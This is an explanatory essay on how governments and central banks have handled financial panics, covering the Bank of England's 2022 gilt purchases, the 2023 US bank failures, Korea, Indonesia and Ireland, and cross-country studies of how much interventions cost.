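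At first the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of bonds a day. The Paypers' *Bank of England to support market functioning* reports that the Bank bought only about £5 billion in the first eight auctions, out of a possible £40 billion. It doubled the daily limit on 10 October, but bought £853 million that day and rejected £263 million of offers, according to Reuters' *Bank of England buys 853 million pounds of bonds* (2022). The next day it extended the programme to index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation, because funds were selling more of them than dealers could absorb.

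The Bank of England (2022) eventually reported buying £19.3 billion of gilts, £12.1 billion of them conventional and £7.2 billion index-linked. This was about a fifth of the up to £90 billion it had been willing to buy over the 13 auctions.

### A large measure with tight limits

The Bank's purchases were small, but they were backed by a large commitment. The Bank could create the money, the Treasury had agreed to bear the losses, and officials could change any detail of the auctions as needed. This is close to Gorton's definition of overwhelming force. The ECB spent much more in its first bond-buying programme, but it did not state that it had any such capacity.

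The Bank limited how long it would buy bonds, which kinds it would buy, and what it would pay. It priced its purchases as a backstop, so that funds would have a reason to sell to ordinary buyers whenever they could, and it refused offers it considered too expensive. The end date was riskier, because funds that expected support to end on a Friday had a reason to sell by Thursday.

A deadline made sense here because the funds could remove the cause of the selling themselves by getting more capital from pension schemes, which had it. The Bank of England said it was giving the funds time to become more resilient and did not intend to provide a permanent backstop. It also had to consider inflation, because buying gilts indefinitely would have pushed long-term interest rates down while the Bank was raising its own rate to slow the economy.

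The timing of the purchases suggests that the deadline had some of the feared effect. The Bank bought nearly three-quarters of its total in the last five days. The addition of index-linked gilts explains only part of this, since the Bank also bought more conventional gilts in those five days than in the previous eight. But funds were supposed to use the time to reduce their borrowing, and selling gilts was one way to do that, so the late rush may mean that the programme was working as planned.

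The government's change of policy also helped calm the market. The prime minister dismissed her chancellor on the day the purchases ended, and his successor reversed most of the tax cuts three days later. The Bank's programme kept the market working until then, but we don't know how gilts would have behaved if the government had held to its original plan.

Officials quickly withdrew the support. HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2022) cut the ceiling on the Bank's gilt holdings from £966 billion to £886 billion on 4 November, which removed roughly the amount the Bank had not used. From 29 November the Bank invited investors to bid for the gilts it had bought. It set no fixed pace and accepted only attractive bids, so that its sales would not disrupt the gilt market again. By mid-January 2023 it had sold them all.

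### Two guaranteed banks in March 2023

Rising interest rates also caused the American bank failures of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had bought long-term bonds when rates were very low. As rates rose, the bonds lost much of their market value. Most of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 that federal insurance covers. After the bank tried to raise capital, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed it on Friday 10 March. Signature Bank in New York failed that Sunday.

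That evening the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that all depositors at both banks would be repaid in full. The FDIC normally has to choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank, which can mean losses for uninsured depositors. Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *‘Systemic risk exception’ invoked to fully protect all Silicon Valley Bank depositors* that officials used an exception for failures that threaten the whole system. Shareholders got no protection. The FDIC would recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors through a special charge on banks, according to socalTECH's *US Treasury Guarantees All SVB Deposits* (2023).

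For other banks, the Federal Reserve (2023) opened the Bank Term Funding Program, which made loans of up to a year against safe securities such as Treasuries. It valued each security at face value. If a bank owned a $100 bond that would sell for only $80, it could borrow the full $100 instead of selling at a $20 loss. The bank still had to repay the whole loan even if the bond was worth less than the loan, and the Treasury promised up to $25 billion to cover any losses to the Federal Reserve. The programme accepted only securities that the bank had owned on 12 March, so nobody could buy cheap bonds and borrow more than they cost.

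Lending more than the security would sell for was much more generous than Bagehot's rule. But the programme covered only certain assets, and officials did not guarantee deposits at any bank that was still open. First Republic, a San Francisco bank with $213 billion of assets at the end of 2022, illustrates the effect of these limits.

### Why $30 billion did not save First Republic

First Republic lent mainly to wealthy households, often through large mortgages at low fixed rates. Examiners had considered it well run. But about two-thirds of its deposits were uninsured, and its mortgages had lost market value as rates rose. On 9 March, when the run on Silicon Valley Bank began, First Republic gained deposits, but this changed quickly, according to the FDIC's internal review.

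| Date in 2023 | Event | Deposits at First Republic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Silicon Valley Bank closes | About $25 billion leaves |
| 13 March | First working day after the guarantee for two banks | About $40 billion leaves |
| 16 March | Eleven large banks deposit $30 billion | Other withdrawals slow, then stabilise the following week |
| 24 April | First Republic publishes its first-quarter results | Large withdrawals resume |
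| 26–28 April | Regulators downgrade the bank on 28 April | More than $10 billion leaves |
| 1 May | Regulators close the bank | JPMorgan Chase takes over all deposits |

The measures of 12 March did not stop this run, since the bank lost more deposits on the next working day than on the Friday. The new lending programme could do little for First Republic because it lent against securities, and the bank's losses were mostly in its mortgages. The bank borrowed instead from the Federal Reserve's ordinary window and from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of federally sponsored lenders. These loans covered the withdrawals but made the bank less profitable. For example, if it earned 3 per cent on $50 billion of old mortgages and borrowed the same sum at 5 per cent, it would lose $1 billion a year.

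The $30 billion from other banks was a deposit, which First Republic would have to repay. In 1998 LTCM's creditors had bought most of the fund, so their money could absorb losses. The money put into First Republic reassured depositors for a few weeks, but the bank's losses remained. The bank planned to raise new capital, shrink and repay the eleven banks, but it did not manage any major part of this. When it disclosed on 24 April that more than $100 billion of deposits had left in the first quarter, depositors started leaving again. After the downgrade four days later, it could no longer borrow more from the Federal Reserve.

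The bank's quarterly reports to regulators show that its insured deposits fell only from about $57 billion at the end of 2022 to $54 billion at the end of March. Over the same three months, its uninsured deposits fell from $119.5 billion to about $21 billion, excluding the $30 billion from the eleven banks. Some customers may have split their money into smaller accounts to get insurance, which would have offset some withdrawals of insured deposits. Even so, almost the entire run came from customers without an explicit guarantee.

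The insured deposits therefore stayed, and no other large American bank failed that spring. The FDIC recorded a loss of $15.6 billion on First Republic, up from an early estimate of $13 billion. But a guarantee on 12 March for all deposits at every bank would not have restored the value of First Republic's mortgages either. It would probably have persuaded most depositors to stay while the bank looked for capital or a buyer, and left the FDIC with a larger bill if it found neither. The FDIC's inspector general reports that the bank was classed as well capitalised at every examination because the official measures did not include the fall in the value of its loans (FDIC OIG, 2023). Testing the bank's real losses in late March, as American officials had done at 19 banks in 2009, might have led to an earlier sale.

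### Did larger force stand behind the smaller steps?

Officials in 1998 and 2022 could identify who was in trouble and why. In 1998 one fund needed capital, and its creditors had enough to supply it. In 2022 one type of fund needed cash, which its own investors had. In 2023 many banks shared the weakness that had destroyed Silicon Valley Bank, so protecting depositors at two of them still left reason to worry about a third. Other banks had plenty of money, but nobody would put enough of it into First Republic as capital.

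Another explanation for the successes is that markets expected the authorities to do much more if the first step failed. This was true in 2022, because the Bank of England announced its larger capacity at the start. The effect of the £19.3 billion it spent cannot be separated from the effect of the £100 billion that the Treasury had authorised. A programme with a firm ceiling of £20 billion might have led funds to sell before the money ran out.

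In 2023 the promise was vaguer. The agencies declared their "commitment to take the necessary steps" to protect savings, a phrase that the lawyers Gutierrez, Greene and Williams (2023) stress in *Treasury, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors*. The Federal Reserve said it would take additional steps as appropriate. These statements did not sufficiently reassure First Republic's uninsured depositors. They may have reassured depositors at stronger banks, most of whom stayed, but those depositors also had less to fear. An implied guarantee is probably most useful to banks that are unlikely to need it. The uninsured depositors who stayed at First Republic lost nothing, which may make the next implied guarantee more convincing and more expensive.

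The evidence for 1998 is mixed. Furfine finds that large American banks with no role in the rescue could borrow at lower rates after it than before the crisis. Lenders may have concluded that the Federal Reserve would not let any large bank fail, or they may simply have learned that these banks had not made LTCM's mistakes.

The behaviour of the 14 firms suggests the opposite. If they had expected the Federal Reserve to pay for LTCM, they would have had good reason to keep their $3.6 billion and wait. They paid because they believed the only alternative was default. The rescue therefore depended on creditors doubting that officials would save the fund, although it may have helped that lenders trusted officials to protect the banks and the payment system. Geithner's advice to keep investors unsure about the extent of support makes more sense here than in a general panic.

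The Council on Foreign Relations' *Relitigating 1998* suggests that letting LTCM fail would not have removed the larger backstop. If the failure had endangered a major regulated bank, officials would probably have rescued the bank, and investors would have learned that large banks were safe to lend to. This is speculation, but it fits what American officials did in 2008 after Lehman failed. It also weakens the claim that letting LTCM fail would have taught creditors to be careful.

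These cases show that officials who have a large backstop can often deal with a contained problem cheaply if they find out who needs money and whether it must be a loan or capital. The cases are not evidence that small steps can replace the backstop. The New York Reserve Bank and the Bank of England also had the advantage of dealing in their own currencies. A central bank whose banks owe dollars abroad can call the same kind of meeting, but the banks' creditors will know that it can run out of dollars.

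## South Korea and Indonesia in 1997, Ireland in 2008: large or decisive measures that failed or overreached

In late 1997, South Korea's banks owed dollars to foreign lenders, and its central bank was running out of dollars. On 4 December the IMF announced a rescue package of $55 billion, one of the largest ever assembled, but foreign banks kept withdrawing their money for almost three more weeks. A month earlier, Indonesia had closed sixteen banks at once to show that it was serious about reform, and depositors withdrew their money from banks that were still open. In September 2008, Ireland guaranteed nearly everything its main banks owed. The guarantee calmed the banks' creditors at first, but two years later the state itself needed a rescue.

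### Korea's $55 billion

Korean banks had taken out short-term dollar loans to fund longer loans to Korean companies. As crises spread through Asia, foreign banks stopped renewing the short-term loans, and the Bank of Korea supplied dollars so that Korean banks could repay them.

IMF staff reached Seoul on 26 November and learned that no more than $9 billion of Korea's $24 billion in official reserves was usable, according to *The Crisis Spreads to Indonesia*, a part of the IMF's official history that also covers Korea. Much of the rest was held at overseas branches of Korean banks, which had committed it to repaying their own debts. About $15 billion of foreign debt would fall due before the end of December, and lenders were renewing at most 30 per cent. At that rate Korea would have to pay out at least $10.5 billion, more than its usable reserves.

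Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-ranking official, had seen how markets responded to a $40 billion package for Mexico in 1995. He concluded that Korea needed at least as much, even if a large part of it was vague and conditional promises.

| Source | Announced on 4 December ($ billion) | Available on 5 December ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | 21 | 5.6 |
| World Bank | up to 10 | 0 |
| Asian Development Bank | up to 4 | 0 |
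| Twelve governments ("second line of defence") | about 20 | 0 |
| Total | up to 55 | 5.6 |

The twelve governments had said only that they were prepared to consider lending if unexpected events created a need and Korea was complying with the IMF's terms. The IMF's negotiators had included this money in their plans until headquarters told them, almost at the last minute, that they could not count on it.

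That left a financing gap in the programme, which the staff closed with an assumption they knew was unrealistic. They had expected lenders to renew 20 per cent of short-term bank loans, but now assumed 80 per cent, according to the IMF evaluation of the Korean programme, or 90 per cent, according to the official history. On $15 billion of maturing debt, a change from 20 to 80 per cent cuts the expected outflow from $12 billion to $3 billion but adds nothing to the reserves.

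The gamble had some logic. A promise that lenders believe may never cost anything, and the evaluators think a firm commitment, with automatic release of the money, might have brought the banks back. But foreign bankers could see from the announcement that its largest parts were conditional. Short-term foreign debt was also much larger than the IMF had first thought. It was about $86 billion at the end of September, but the IMF's first figure of $66 billion had left out borrowing by Korean banks' foreign branches.

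On 7 December two leading presidential candidates said they would try to renegotiate the deal, and a leaked IMF report revealed how low the reserves were. The governments behind the second line hesitated to release any of it. Korea raised its overnight interest rate from about 13 per cent to 30 per cent during December, yet the won fell from 1,163 to 1,964 per dollar. Higher rates did little because foreign banks worried about being repaid, and the rules kept most other foreign investors out of Korea's bond and money markets.

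Korean banks' short-term foreign debt fell from $49 billion at the end of November to $33 billion at the end of December, as foreign lenders withdrew nearly three times the amount of the IMF's first payment.

### How foreign banks agreed to stay

After the presidential election of 18 December, Korean, American and IMF officials decided to press foreign banks to renew their loans. The winner, Kim Dae-jung, had by then publicly backed the IMF programme. Finance ministries and central banks in the industrial countries contacted the large banks in their countries, which contacted other banks. On 24 December the banks agreed to keep existing credit lines open while they negotiated longer terms, and the IMF agreed to pay out its loan faster. In its letter to the IMF that day, the Government of Korea (1997) listed the talks with banks alongside a faster programme of reforms.

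Each bank still had a reason to withdraw while the others kept lending, as LTCM's creditors did the following year. Officials therefore monitored every bank's renewals daily, with substantial help from the IMF, and the evaluators consider this monitoring crucial. On 16 January the banks extended their commitment to the end of March. In April they exchanged about $22 billion of loans due in 1998 for loans of one to three years guaranteed by the Korean government. By then the won had recovered to around 1,400 per dollar. The borrowers repaid all the extended loans, much of the debt early, so the government never had to pay out on its guarantee.

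The repayments are good evidence that Korea's immediate problem was a shortage of dollars rather than debts it could never repay. The effects of the rollover, the faster IMF payments and the new president's support are harder to separate, since all three came within a week. The rollover probably mattered most, because it stopped the withdrawals that faster payments could only finance.

The same agreement might have been possible three weeks earlier. IMF management had raised the idea with the major governments before the first package, but the governments feared that pressure on banks in Korea would make lenders pull out of other emerging economies. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Recent Capital Account Crises* partly excuses the delay, suggesting that governments may have needed to see the first strategy fail. The official history is more critical and says that if the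 programme had a major flaw, it was that officials considered a standstill on repayments so late.

The excuse is partly valid, because some creditors would not have committed before the election. It doesn't justify advertising $20 billion that nobody had agreed to lend. The evaluators argue that if officials had admitted how little money was available, they might have looked for an alternative sooner. The programme had forecast growth of 2.5 per cent for 1998, but the economy shrank by 6.7 per cent before recovering strongly the next year. Much of the contraction would have happened anyway, because Korean companies were deeply in debt and the banks needed restructuring.

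The rollover worked partly because a limited number of large banks held most of the debt, and governments could telephone them. Indonesia could not easily copy it, because companies outside finance owed most of the country's foreign debt, and their lenders were harder to bring together.

### Indonesia's sixteen banks

Perhaps one in ten of Indonesia's 238 banks was insolvent before the crisis began in Thailand in July 1997. The central bank had kept the insolvent ones open with regular injections of cash. In August the government let the rupiah float and the central bank cut back its lending, which exposed the weak banks. By 8 October the rupiah had lost more than a third of its value against the dollar, so the bank closures that followed cannot have started the currency crisis.

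On 1 November 1997, a day after agreeing its first IMF programme, Indonesia's government closed sixteen banks, as the Centre for Public Impact's *Banking reform Indonesia* recounts. Two had prominent links to the family of President Suharto, who had ruled for three decades. Negotiators had identified ten more insolvent banks, but these stayed open under central bank supervision, and the authorities insisted on keeping the arrangement secret.

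The sixteen closed banks held only about 3 per cent of deposits, and the IMF team concluded that a general run was unlikely. The government promised their depositors up to 20 million rupiah (about $5,000) each. This covered most accounts but only around a fifth of the money. Thailand had given a general guarantee of bank deposits two months earlier, but IMF officials had argued over that decision and were reluctant to repeat it. They did not want to spend scarce public money on large depositors at unsound, politically connected banks.

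A depositor with 100 million rupiah in a private bank that was still open might have heard that officials had not closed all the bad banks, and put the chance that hers would close next at one in twenty. Even if the same guarantee applied, she could lose up to 80 million rupiah, an expected loss of up to 4 million. Moving the money to a state bank, which she expected the government to support, would cost her almost nothing. Because nobody had told her which ten banks were under supervision, the same calculation applied to every private bank.

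Depositors moved their money, mostly to state-owned and foreign banks, though some took it out of the banking system. The central bank lent heavily to the banks that were losing deposits, which increased the money supply and weakened the rupiah further. Suharto announced that the government would close no more banks. He fell ill in December and did not appear in public for two weeks, during which the rupiah lost another third of its value. In January 1998 the government guaranteed all bank deposits and most other bank debts.

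### How much did the closures matter?

The IMF history quotes several critics. The economists Steven Radelet and Jeffrey Sachs called the decision to leave large depositors unprotected "egregious", and Grenville, who also reviewed Geithner's memoir, wrote that the limited guarantee did nothing to restrain runs on the banks that stayed open. IMF staff acknowledged in a confidential January 1998 report that closing the sixteen banks without protecting deposits elsewhere had led to a "flight to safety".

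The Independent Evaluation Office accepts that the closures made the crisis worse but disagrees about the remedy. It argues that the banking crisis was not yet systemic in November, because most of the money that left private banks went to other banks in Indonesia. It therefore considers a partial guarantee reasonable, though the guarantee could have been larger and covered all banks. In its view, the main mistake was that the government had no comprehensive plan for weak banks, did not explain how it chose the sixteen, and did not apply the same criteria to the rest.

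Five months later, in April 1998, a new Indonesian agency took over seven banks with 16 per cent of the system's assets and closed seven smaller ones, without causing disruption. This intervention was much larger than the one in November. The agency applied uniform criteria, published its reasons and made better arrangements for repaying depositors. But the blanket guarantee was also in force by then, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the clearer plan or the guarantee kept depositors calm.

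The November run helped undermine the currency even if, as the evaluators claim, it wasn't systemic. Private banks that lost deposits to state banks still needed cash, and the central bank's efforts to supply it weakened the currency. The closures probably started a run on private banks that might otherwise have come later or spread less widely. But they do not explain most of the economic collapse, in which output fell by about 13 per cent in 1998. Suharto's illness, his policy reversals, riots against the ethnic Chinese minority and companies' foreign debts also contributed.

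East Asia Forum's *How Indonesia reformed its risky financial sector* (2015) credits the guarantee with restoring confidence and stopping the runs. But the Independent Evaluation Office finds that officials prepared it so badly that it covered even some claims of bank insiders and professional lenders. The office also finds that abuse of the guarantee raised the cost of repairing the banks, which it puts at more than 50 per cent of annual output. McLeod (2025), in *Dealing with Bank System Failure*, estimates that the banking collapse and the bailout of depositors cost the general public, and the poor in particular, about 40 per cent of annual output.

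Calming depositors does not account for all of this cost. Kovanen, Frecaut and colleagues (2001), in *Indonesia*, an IMF staff study, blame an explosion in costs on long delays in carrying out the plan. McLeod's complaint about fairness is still convincing, because a guarantee for every creditor makes taxpayers repay people who had profited from high interest rates at badly run banks.

### Ireland guarantees almost everything

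On the night of 29 September 2008, two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, Irish ministers decided to guarantee the main liabilities of the country's domestic banks for two years. The guarantee left out very few creditors. It covered deposits, loans from other banks, ordinary bonds and some subordinated debt, which is repaid after other debt. The guaranteed liabilities totaled roughly €400 billion, about twice Ireland's annual economic output.

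Investors believed the promise at first, and money returned to the banks. But the banks had lent heavily against property, and prices were collapsing. A guarantee of this size can ruin a government even if most of the loans are sound. If the guaranteed debts are twice annual output and the banks' assets fall 15 per cent short of covering them, the government must pay 30 per cent of annual output.

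The state took on the losses by trying to keep the banks open. Closing a bank that had run out of capital would have forced the government to honour the guarantee on that bank's debts at once. It supplied new capital instead, so public money absorbed losses that creditors might otherwise have shared. In January 2009 it nationalised Anglo Irish Bank, a large lender to property developers. A new state agency then bought the banks' biggest property loans for less than half their face value on average, which forced the banks to recognise their losses and seek more capital. The state eventually put in about €64 billion, more than a third of a year's output.

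In 2010 bank support pushed the government's deficit to about 32 per cent of output. Large amounts of bank debt matured that September as the original guarantee ended, and investors, who had begun to doubt the government's promises, were unwilling to lend again. The banks borrowed from the European Central Bank instead. In November Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue, with €17.5 billion from its own reserves and the rest from the IMF, the new European rescue funds and individual governments.

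The guarantee was only one of the causes. Tax revenue from property had also collapsed, and the deficit would have exceeded a tenth of output even without the payments to banks. The banks would have had losses without the guarantee, but it determined who would pay for them and made it very difficult for the government to change its mind.

### What the Irish inquiries found

The best-known defence of the decision is *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010), a report to the finance minister by the governor of Ireland's central bank. According to The Irish Times' *Main points of Honohan report*, it found that the banking system faced collapse and that "it is hard to argue with the view" that Ireland needed an extensive guarantee. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, says the report judged that a collapse would have cost tens of billions more than the guarantee did.

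Officials also had poor information. The banks had no reliable models for predicting loan losses that had been tested on Irish data, and the central bank's stress tests were too weak. There had been warnings, however. The central bank's 2004 financial stability report was reassuring about the system as a whole, but an attached article by one of the bank's economists estimated that property was overvalued by 55 to 63 per cent. Honohan and his co-authors describe the regulators' later attempts to intervene as "delayed and timid".

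Officials had considered a guarantee well before the night they adopted it. A later parliamentary inquiry found that they had noted the option in January, February and June 2008, according to The Irish Times' *Five things we’ve learned from the report*. They had also held a month of intensive meetings and were preparing legislation to nationalise a troubled lender. These findings weaken the claim that ministers had no alternative, because they had about eight months to send outside examiners into the banks, as Paulson did at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and to prepare a narrower measure.

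The defence of the Irish guarantee is strongest for deposits and short-term debt, whose holders could withdraw their money within days. It is much weaker for subordinated debt, and the Honohan report also had reservations about covering it. Holders of bonds that were not due for years could not join a run, so guaranteeing them protected investors without making the banks safer in the short term. The American guarantee two weeks later covered new bank bonds but not existing ones.

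The estimate that a collapse would have cost more also compares the guarantee with the worst alternative. Ireland could have guaranteed deposits and new borrowing, nationalised the weakest lender and left existing long-term bondholders exposed to losses. This would still have been expensive, because deposits and short-term loans made up much of what the banks owed, and it might have frightened lenders at a very dangerous moment. But the government could still have made some creditors pay once it knew how large the losses were.

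### When the remedies conflict

Korea's large measures failed because lenders did not believe in them. Indonesia acted decisively on only part of its banking system, and Ireland promised more than it could afford if the losses were large. The remedy for one of these failures can cause another. Indonesia responded to its incomplete protection by guaranteeing almost everyone, which left its taxpayers with a bill much like Ireland's. Ireland could have reduced its exposure by covering fewer creditors, but leaving out the wrong ones would have risked the kind of run that Indonesia suffered.

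This conflict is more serious when borrowers cannot repay their debts in full. Korean banks could repay the debts covered by the rollover if they had time, so their government could guarantee $22 billion and pay nothing. Irish banks could not repay theirs in full, so a more convincing promise would only have committed the state more firmly to losses it did not yet know about.

Officials could have checked some of this beforehand. Korea's rescuers knew they had $5.6 billion ready against $49 billion of short-term bank debt. Indonesia's rescuers knew of ten insolvent banks that they were leaving open. Irish ministers knew the guarantee was far larger than the economy, although they did not know how bad the loans were. Gorton's definition of overwhelming force requires resources that are credible as well as large, so a supporter of the approach can argue that Korea never used overwhelming force.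 That argument is fair if officials apply the same test before announcing a package, not after seeing whether it works.

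## What studies of many interventions have measured: size, speed, promises and cost

Laws, loans and luck differ from one crisis to the next, so economists have also compared many crises at once. Their databases record how governments responded to each panic and what the response cost. But officials choose a response after seeing how bad the crisis is, so it is hard to tell from such data whether a larger or faster response would have worked better. Studies that focus on a narrower question, such as the effect of a single announcement or the difference between banks that did and did not receive aid, avoid part of this problem.

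### What the databases count

Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, list 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. A crisis normally enters the list when banks are in serious distress and the government has used at least three of six measures:

- closing banks or freezing deposits
- nationalising important banks
- spending at least 3 per cent of annual output on restructuring banks
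- lending banks at least 5 per cent of their deposits and foreign debts
- guaranteeing bank debts broadly
- buying assets worth at least 5 per cent of output

Very heavy losses are enough on their own, for example if restructuring costs exceed 5 per cent of output.

| Median crisis | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost to the government (% of annual output) | 6.7 | 7.5 |
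| Peak share of loans in default or close to it (%) | 11 | 30 |
| Output lost over four years (% of one year's output) | 31.8 | 10.8 |

Rich countries lose far more output even though their governments pay slightly less. Laeven and Valencia suggest that larger financial systems do more damage when they fail. They also warn that the output losses include the effects of other shocks, so a banking crisis may have caused only part of them.

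In *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (2021; published in *The Review of Financial Studies* in 2026), Metrick and Schmelzing start with government interventions rather than with crises. They record 1,946 interventions, beginning with the Roman Senate's response to a financial crisis in AD 33. About 1,200 took place during 456 crises that appear on at least one of four standard lists. The rest belong to 455 episodes that appear on none of the lists. They call these episodes "candidate crises".

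They measure how far output per person fell below its earlier trend over the next five years. Compared with ordinary years, the yearly shortfalls added up to 17.6 per cent of a year's output after the recognised crises and 9.2 per cent after the candidate crises. Early intervention may explain the smaller losses after the candidate crises. But some of these episodes may have been small crises that earlier researchers missed, and others may have involved no real threat.

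The database also shows that a government's choice of tools depends on what it can support. Richer and more democratic countries are more likely to guarantee bank debts, and heavily indebted ones are less likely to. Countries with flexible exchange rates do more emergency lending, because a central bank defending a fixed rate risks weakening its currency when it lends freely. Capital injections have been the most common intervention since the early 1970s, so Bagehot's advice on lending now covers only part of what governments do.

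### Why the worst crises make force look harmful

Suppose there are ten severe crises, which would each cost 12 per cent of output without a forceful response, and ten mild ones, which would each cost 2 per cent. Force reduces the cost of any crisis by a quarter. Officials use it in eight of the severe crises and two of the mild ones. The average cost with force is then

(8 × 9 + 2 × 1.5) / 10 = 7.5 per cent,

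and the average cost without it is

(2 × 12 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 4 per cent.

A researcher who compared these averages would conclude that force nearly doubles the cost of a crisis, even though it reduced the cost of every crisis. Economists call this the selection problem. The problem is worse if force sometimes prevents crises, because those crises may never enter the data.

In *The Use of Blanket Guarantees in Banking Crises* (Laeven and Valencia, 2008), banks' need for central bank loans appeared to grow faster after a country agreed a programme with the IMF. The likely reason is that countries turn to the IMF when confidence is already collapsing.

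The American bank failures of March 2023 show how selection can mislead even experts. On 24 March, two weeks after Silicon Valley Bank closed, *The March 2023 Bank Interventions in Long-Run Context* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2023) examined 57 earlier crises in which governments had combined emergency lending with deposit guarantees. Standard lists classed 45 of these (79 per cent) as systemic, compared with 52 per cent of all the crises in the database. Metrick and Schmelzing inferred that the world was "already in the midst of a systemic event".

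Laeven and Valencia do not count the American episode as systemic. They think early intervention stopped the runs from spreading, and emergency lending peaked at about 1 per cent of American banks' liabilities. The earlier governments had probably used this combination because their banks were already in serious trouble, so the pattern was weak evidence of what would happen when officials used the combination within days. The inference was also partly circular, because some of the lists use the government's response to decide whether a crisis was systemic.

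Switzerland came closer to the threshold that month. Its central bank lent 168 billion francs, about a fifth of annual output, when Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, failed. The loans equalled 4.5 per cent of the banking system's liabilities, just below the 5 per cent that counts as extensive lending. Even if they had exceeded 5 per cent, Switzerland would have needed two more measures to qualify as a crisis case. A database that defines crises this way helps researchers study crises that became severe, but it leaves out many of the cases that would show whether prompt action can prevent them.

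Metrick and Schmelzing say this problem prevents a straightforward test of which interventions reduce losses. Some researchers have dealt with part of it by comparing countries under similar financial stress. Liang and colleagues describe work by Romer and Romer, who built an index of credit disruption in 24 advanced economies and used it to predict growth. The US index reached the highest level in the sample in late 2008 but fell to zero by early 2011. American output was in line with the prediction after two years and notably above it after four. In Italy, Portugal and Spain, output was almost 10 per cent below the prediction.

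This comparison is fairer than one that ignores severity, and it supports the view that the American response helped. It may understate the benefit, because a rescue that quickly reduces financial stress also raises the growth the index predicts. But the United States also had its own currency and a large stimulus, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bank rescue.

### Did guarantees and open-ended lending raise the cost?

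Patrick Honohan, who later led the Irish central bank's inquiry into the 2008 guarantee, made an influential case against generous support while at the World Bank. In *Controlling Fiscal Costs of Banking Crises*, Honohan and Klingebiel (2000) studied 40 crises in 34 countries. They classified each government as strict or accommodating on several policies and estimated how much each accommodating choice added to its costs, after allowing for high interest rates and falling share prices.

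| Accommodating policy | Estimated increase in the government's cost |
|---|---|
| Open-ended central bank lending | 165% |
| Letting insolvent banks stay open | 121% |
| Relaxing other banking rules | 119% |
| Recapitalising banks repeatedly | 112% |
| Unlimited guarantee of deposits | 56% |
| Debt relief for borrowers | 51% |

Lending counted as open-ended if it lasted more than a year and exceeded the banks' total capital. By these estimates, a crisis that would otherwise cost 4 per cent of output would cost 6.2 per cent with an unlimited guarantee and 10.6 per cent with open-ended lending. The guarantee estimate is less certain because it was not statistically significant in the version of the model that produced these figures, though it was in others.

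Honohan and Klingebiel also calculated that a government that was strict on everything would pay about 1 per cent of output, and one that was accommodating on everything would pay more than 60 per cent. They warn against taking these estimates literally, because both lie outside the range of the data and depend on the model's mathematical form. They found no sign that accommodating policies sped up recovery, and open-ended lending was associated with larger output losses.

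These results do not simply favour small measures over large ones. Repeatedly recapitalising a bank is an incremental response that gives it too little capital the first time. Letting insolvent banks stay open delays deciding who will bear the losses. The strict policies in the study include closing such banks promptly or fully restoring their capital at once. American officials came close to this in 2009, when they measured capital gaps and promised to fill them.

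The selection problem applies here too, since governments may guarantee deposits because a crisis is already expensive. To check for this, Honohan and Klingebiel predicted each government's choice of policy from its level of corruption, its legal tradition and the year its crisis began. When they used the predicted policies in place of the actual ones, the results hardly changed.

This check has three weaknesses. Corruption can raise the cost directly, for example by making bad loans to well-connected borrowers harder to collect. Crises that began in the same year may also have been severe for the same reason. And with about 40 crises spread over 14 starting years, the predicted policies would closely match the actual ones even if severity had determined both.

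Several later studies nevertheless reached similar conclusions. Repullo reports that a 2004 study by Claessens, Klingebiel and Laeven found that the same policies added significantly to costs. Hoggarth, Reidhill and Sinclair (2004), in *On the resolution of banking crises*, concluded that central bank lending and blanket guarantees had stopped the panic in nearly every recent systemic crisis, but at a cost to the budget. They also thought open-ended lending had prolonged crises. *The fiscal costs of systemic banking crises* (2017), which covers 65 crises since 1980, found higher costs where governments had guaranteed bank debts.

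In their 2008 study of 42 crises, Laeven and Valencia argue that earlier work overstated the cost of guarantees because governments use them in severe crises, often together with heavy central bank lending. In their data, a guarantee adds substantially to the cost only when the central bank is also lending heavily. The large amounts of new money created by this lending can weaken the currency, which makes foreign debts harder to repay and causes new losses for banks and their borrowers, as in Indonesia.

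The same study tested whether guarantees calm depositors by checking whether banks needed less help from the central bank afterwards. Central bank lending slowed after the announcements, but most of the effect came after the third month. Foreign lenders kept withdrawing money even where the guarantee covered them, and withdrew fastest in the first three months. The published version of *The use of blanket guarantees in banking crises* found that withdrawals by foreigners were much larger than withdrawals from foreign-currency deposits, some of which belonged to residents, so fear of devaluation does not seem to explain why foreigners left.

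Announcing a plan to restructure banks reduced the banks' need for central bank loans much more than announcing a guarantee did. Restructuring plans often come late, when a panic may already be fading, so this difference may exaggerate their effect. Still, the finding fits the American experience with the 2009 stress tests.

The cost to the government can also differ from the cost to society. If a government pays depositors $10 billion that they would otherwise have lost, taxpayers lose $10 billion and depositors gain the same amount. *Costs of banking system instability*, a study of 24 crises, makes this distinction, and Honohan and Klingebiel accept it. They add that large rescues often follow real waste on bad loans and can lead to damaging taxes or inflation.

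The evidence that long-lasting loans to insolvent banks are expensive is fairly strong, because the studies agree and the reason is clear. The evidence against guarantees is weaker. It supports keeping guarantees brief and repairing the banks while the guarantees are in force, but it does not show that a government facing a run would save money by refusing to give a guarantee.

### What is known about delay

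The evidence on speed comes mostly from comparisons between governments that repaired their banks and governments that put it off. None of these studies randomly assigned when governments acted.

Low- and middle-income countries tend to lend to banks for much longer than rich countries before they recapitalise or restructure them. Laeven and Valencia give two reasons. Officials may not know whether banks are illiquid or insolvent, and the government may not have the money to restore the banks' capital. The lack of money makes delay look more harmful than it is, because a government without money would probably have a worse crisis even if it acted quickly.

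There is some evidence that early spending can pay for itself. *The fiscal costs of systemic banking crises* compares governments' direct spending on banks with the later rise in public debt, and suggests that immediate intervention may be cheaper in the long run. Laeven and Valencia (2012), in *Resolution of Banking Crises*, argue that swift action helped keep the direct costs of the 2007–2009 crisis below those of earlier crises. But they also credit guarantees, asset purchases, low interest rates and government spending, so speed was only one of several differences.

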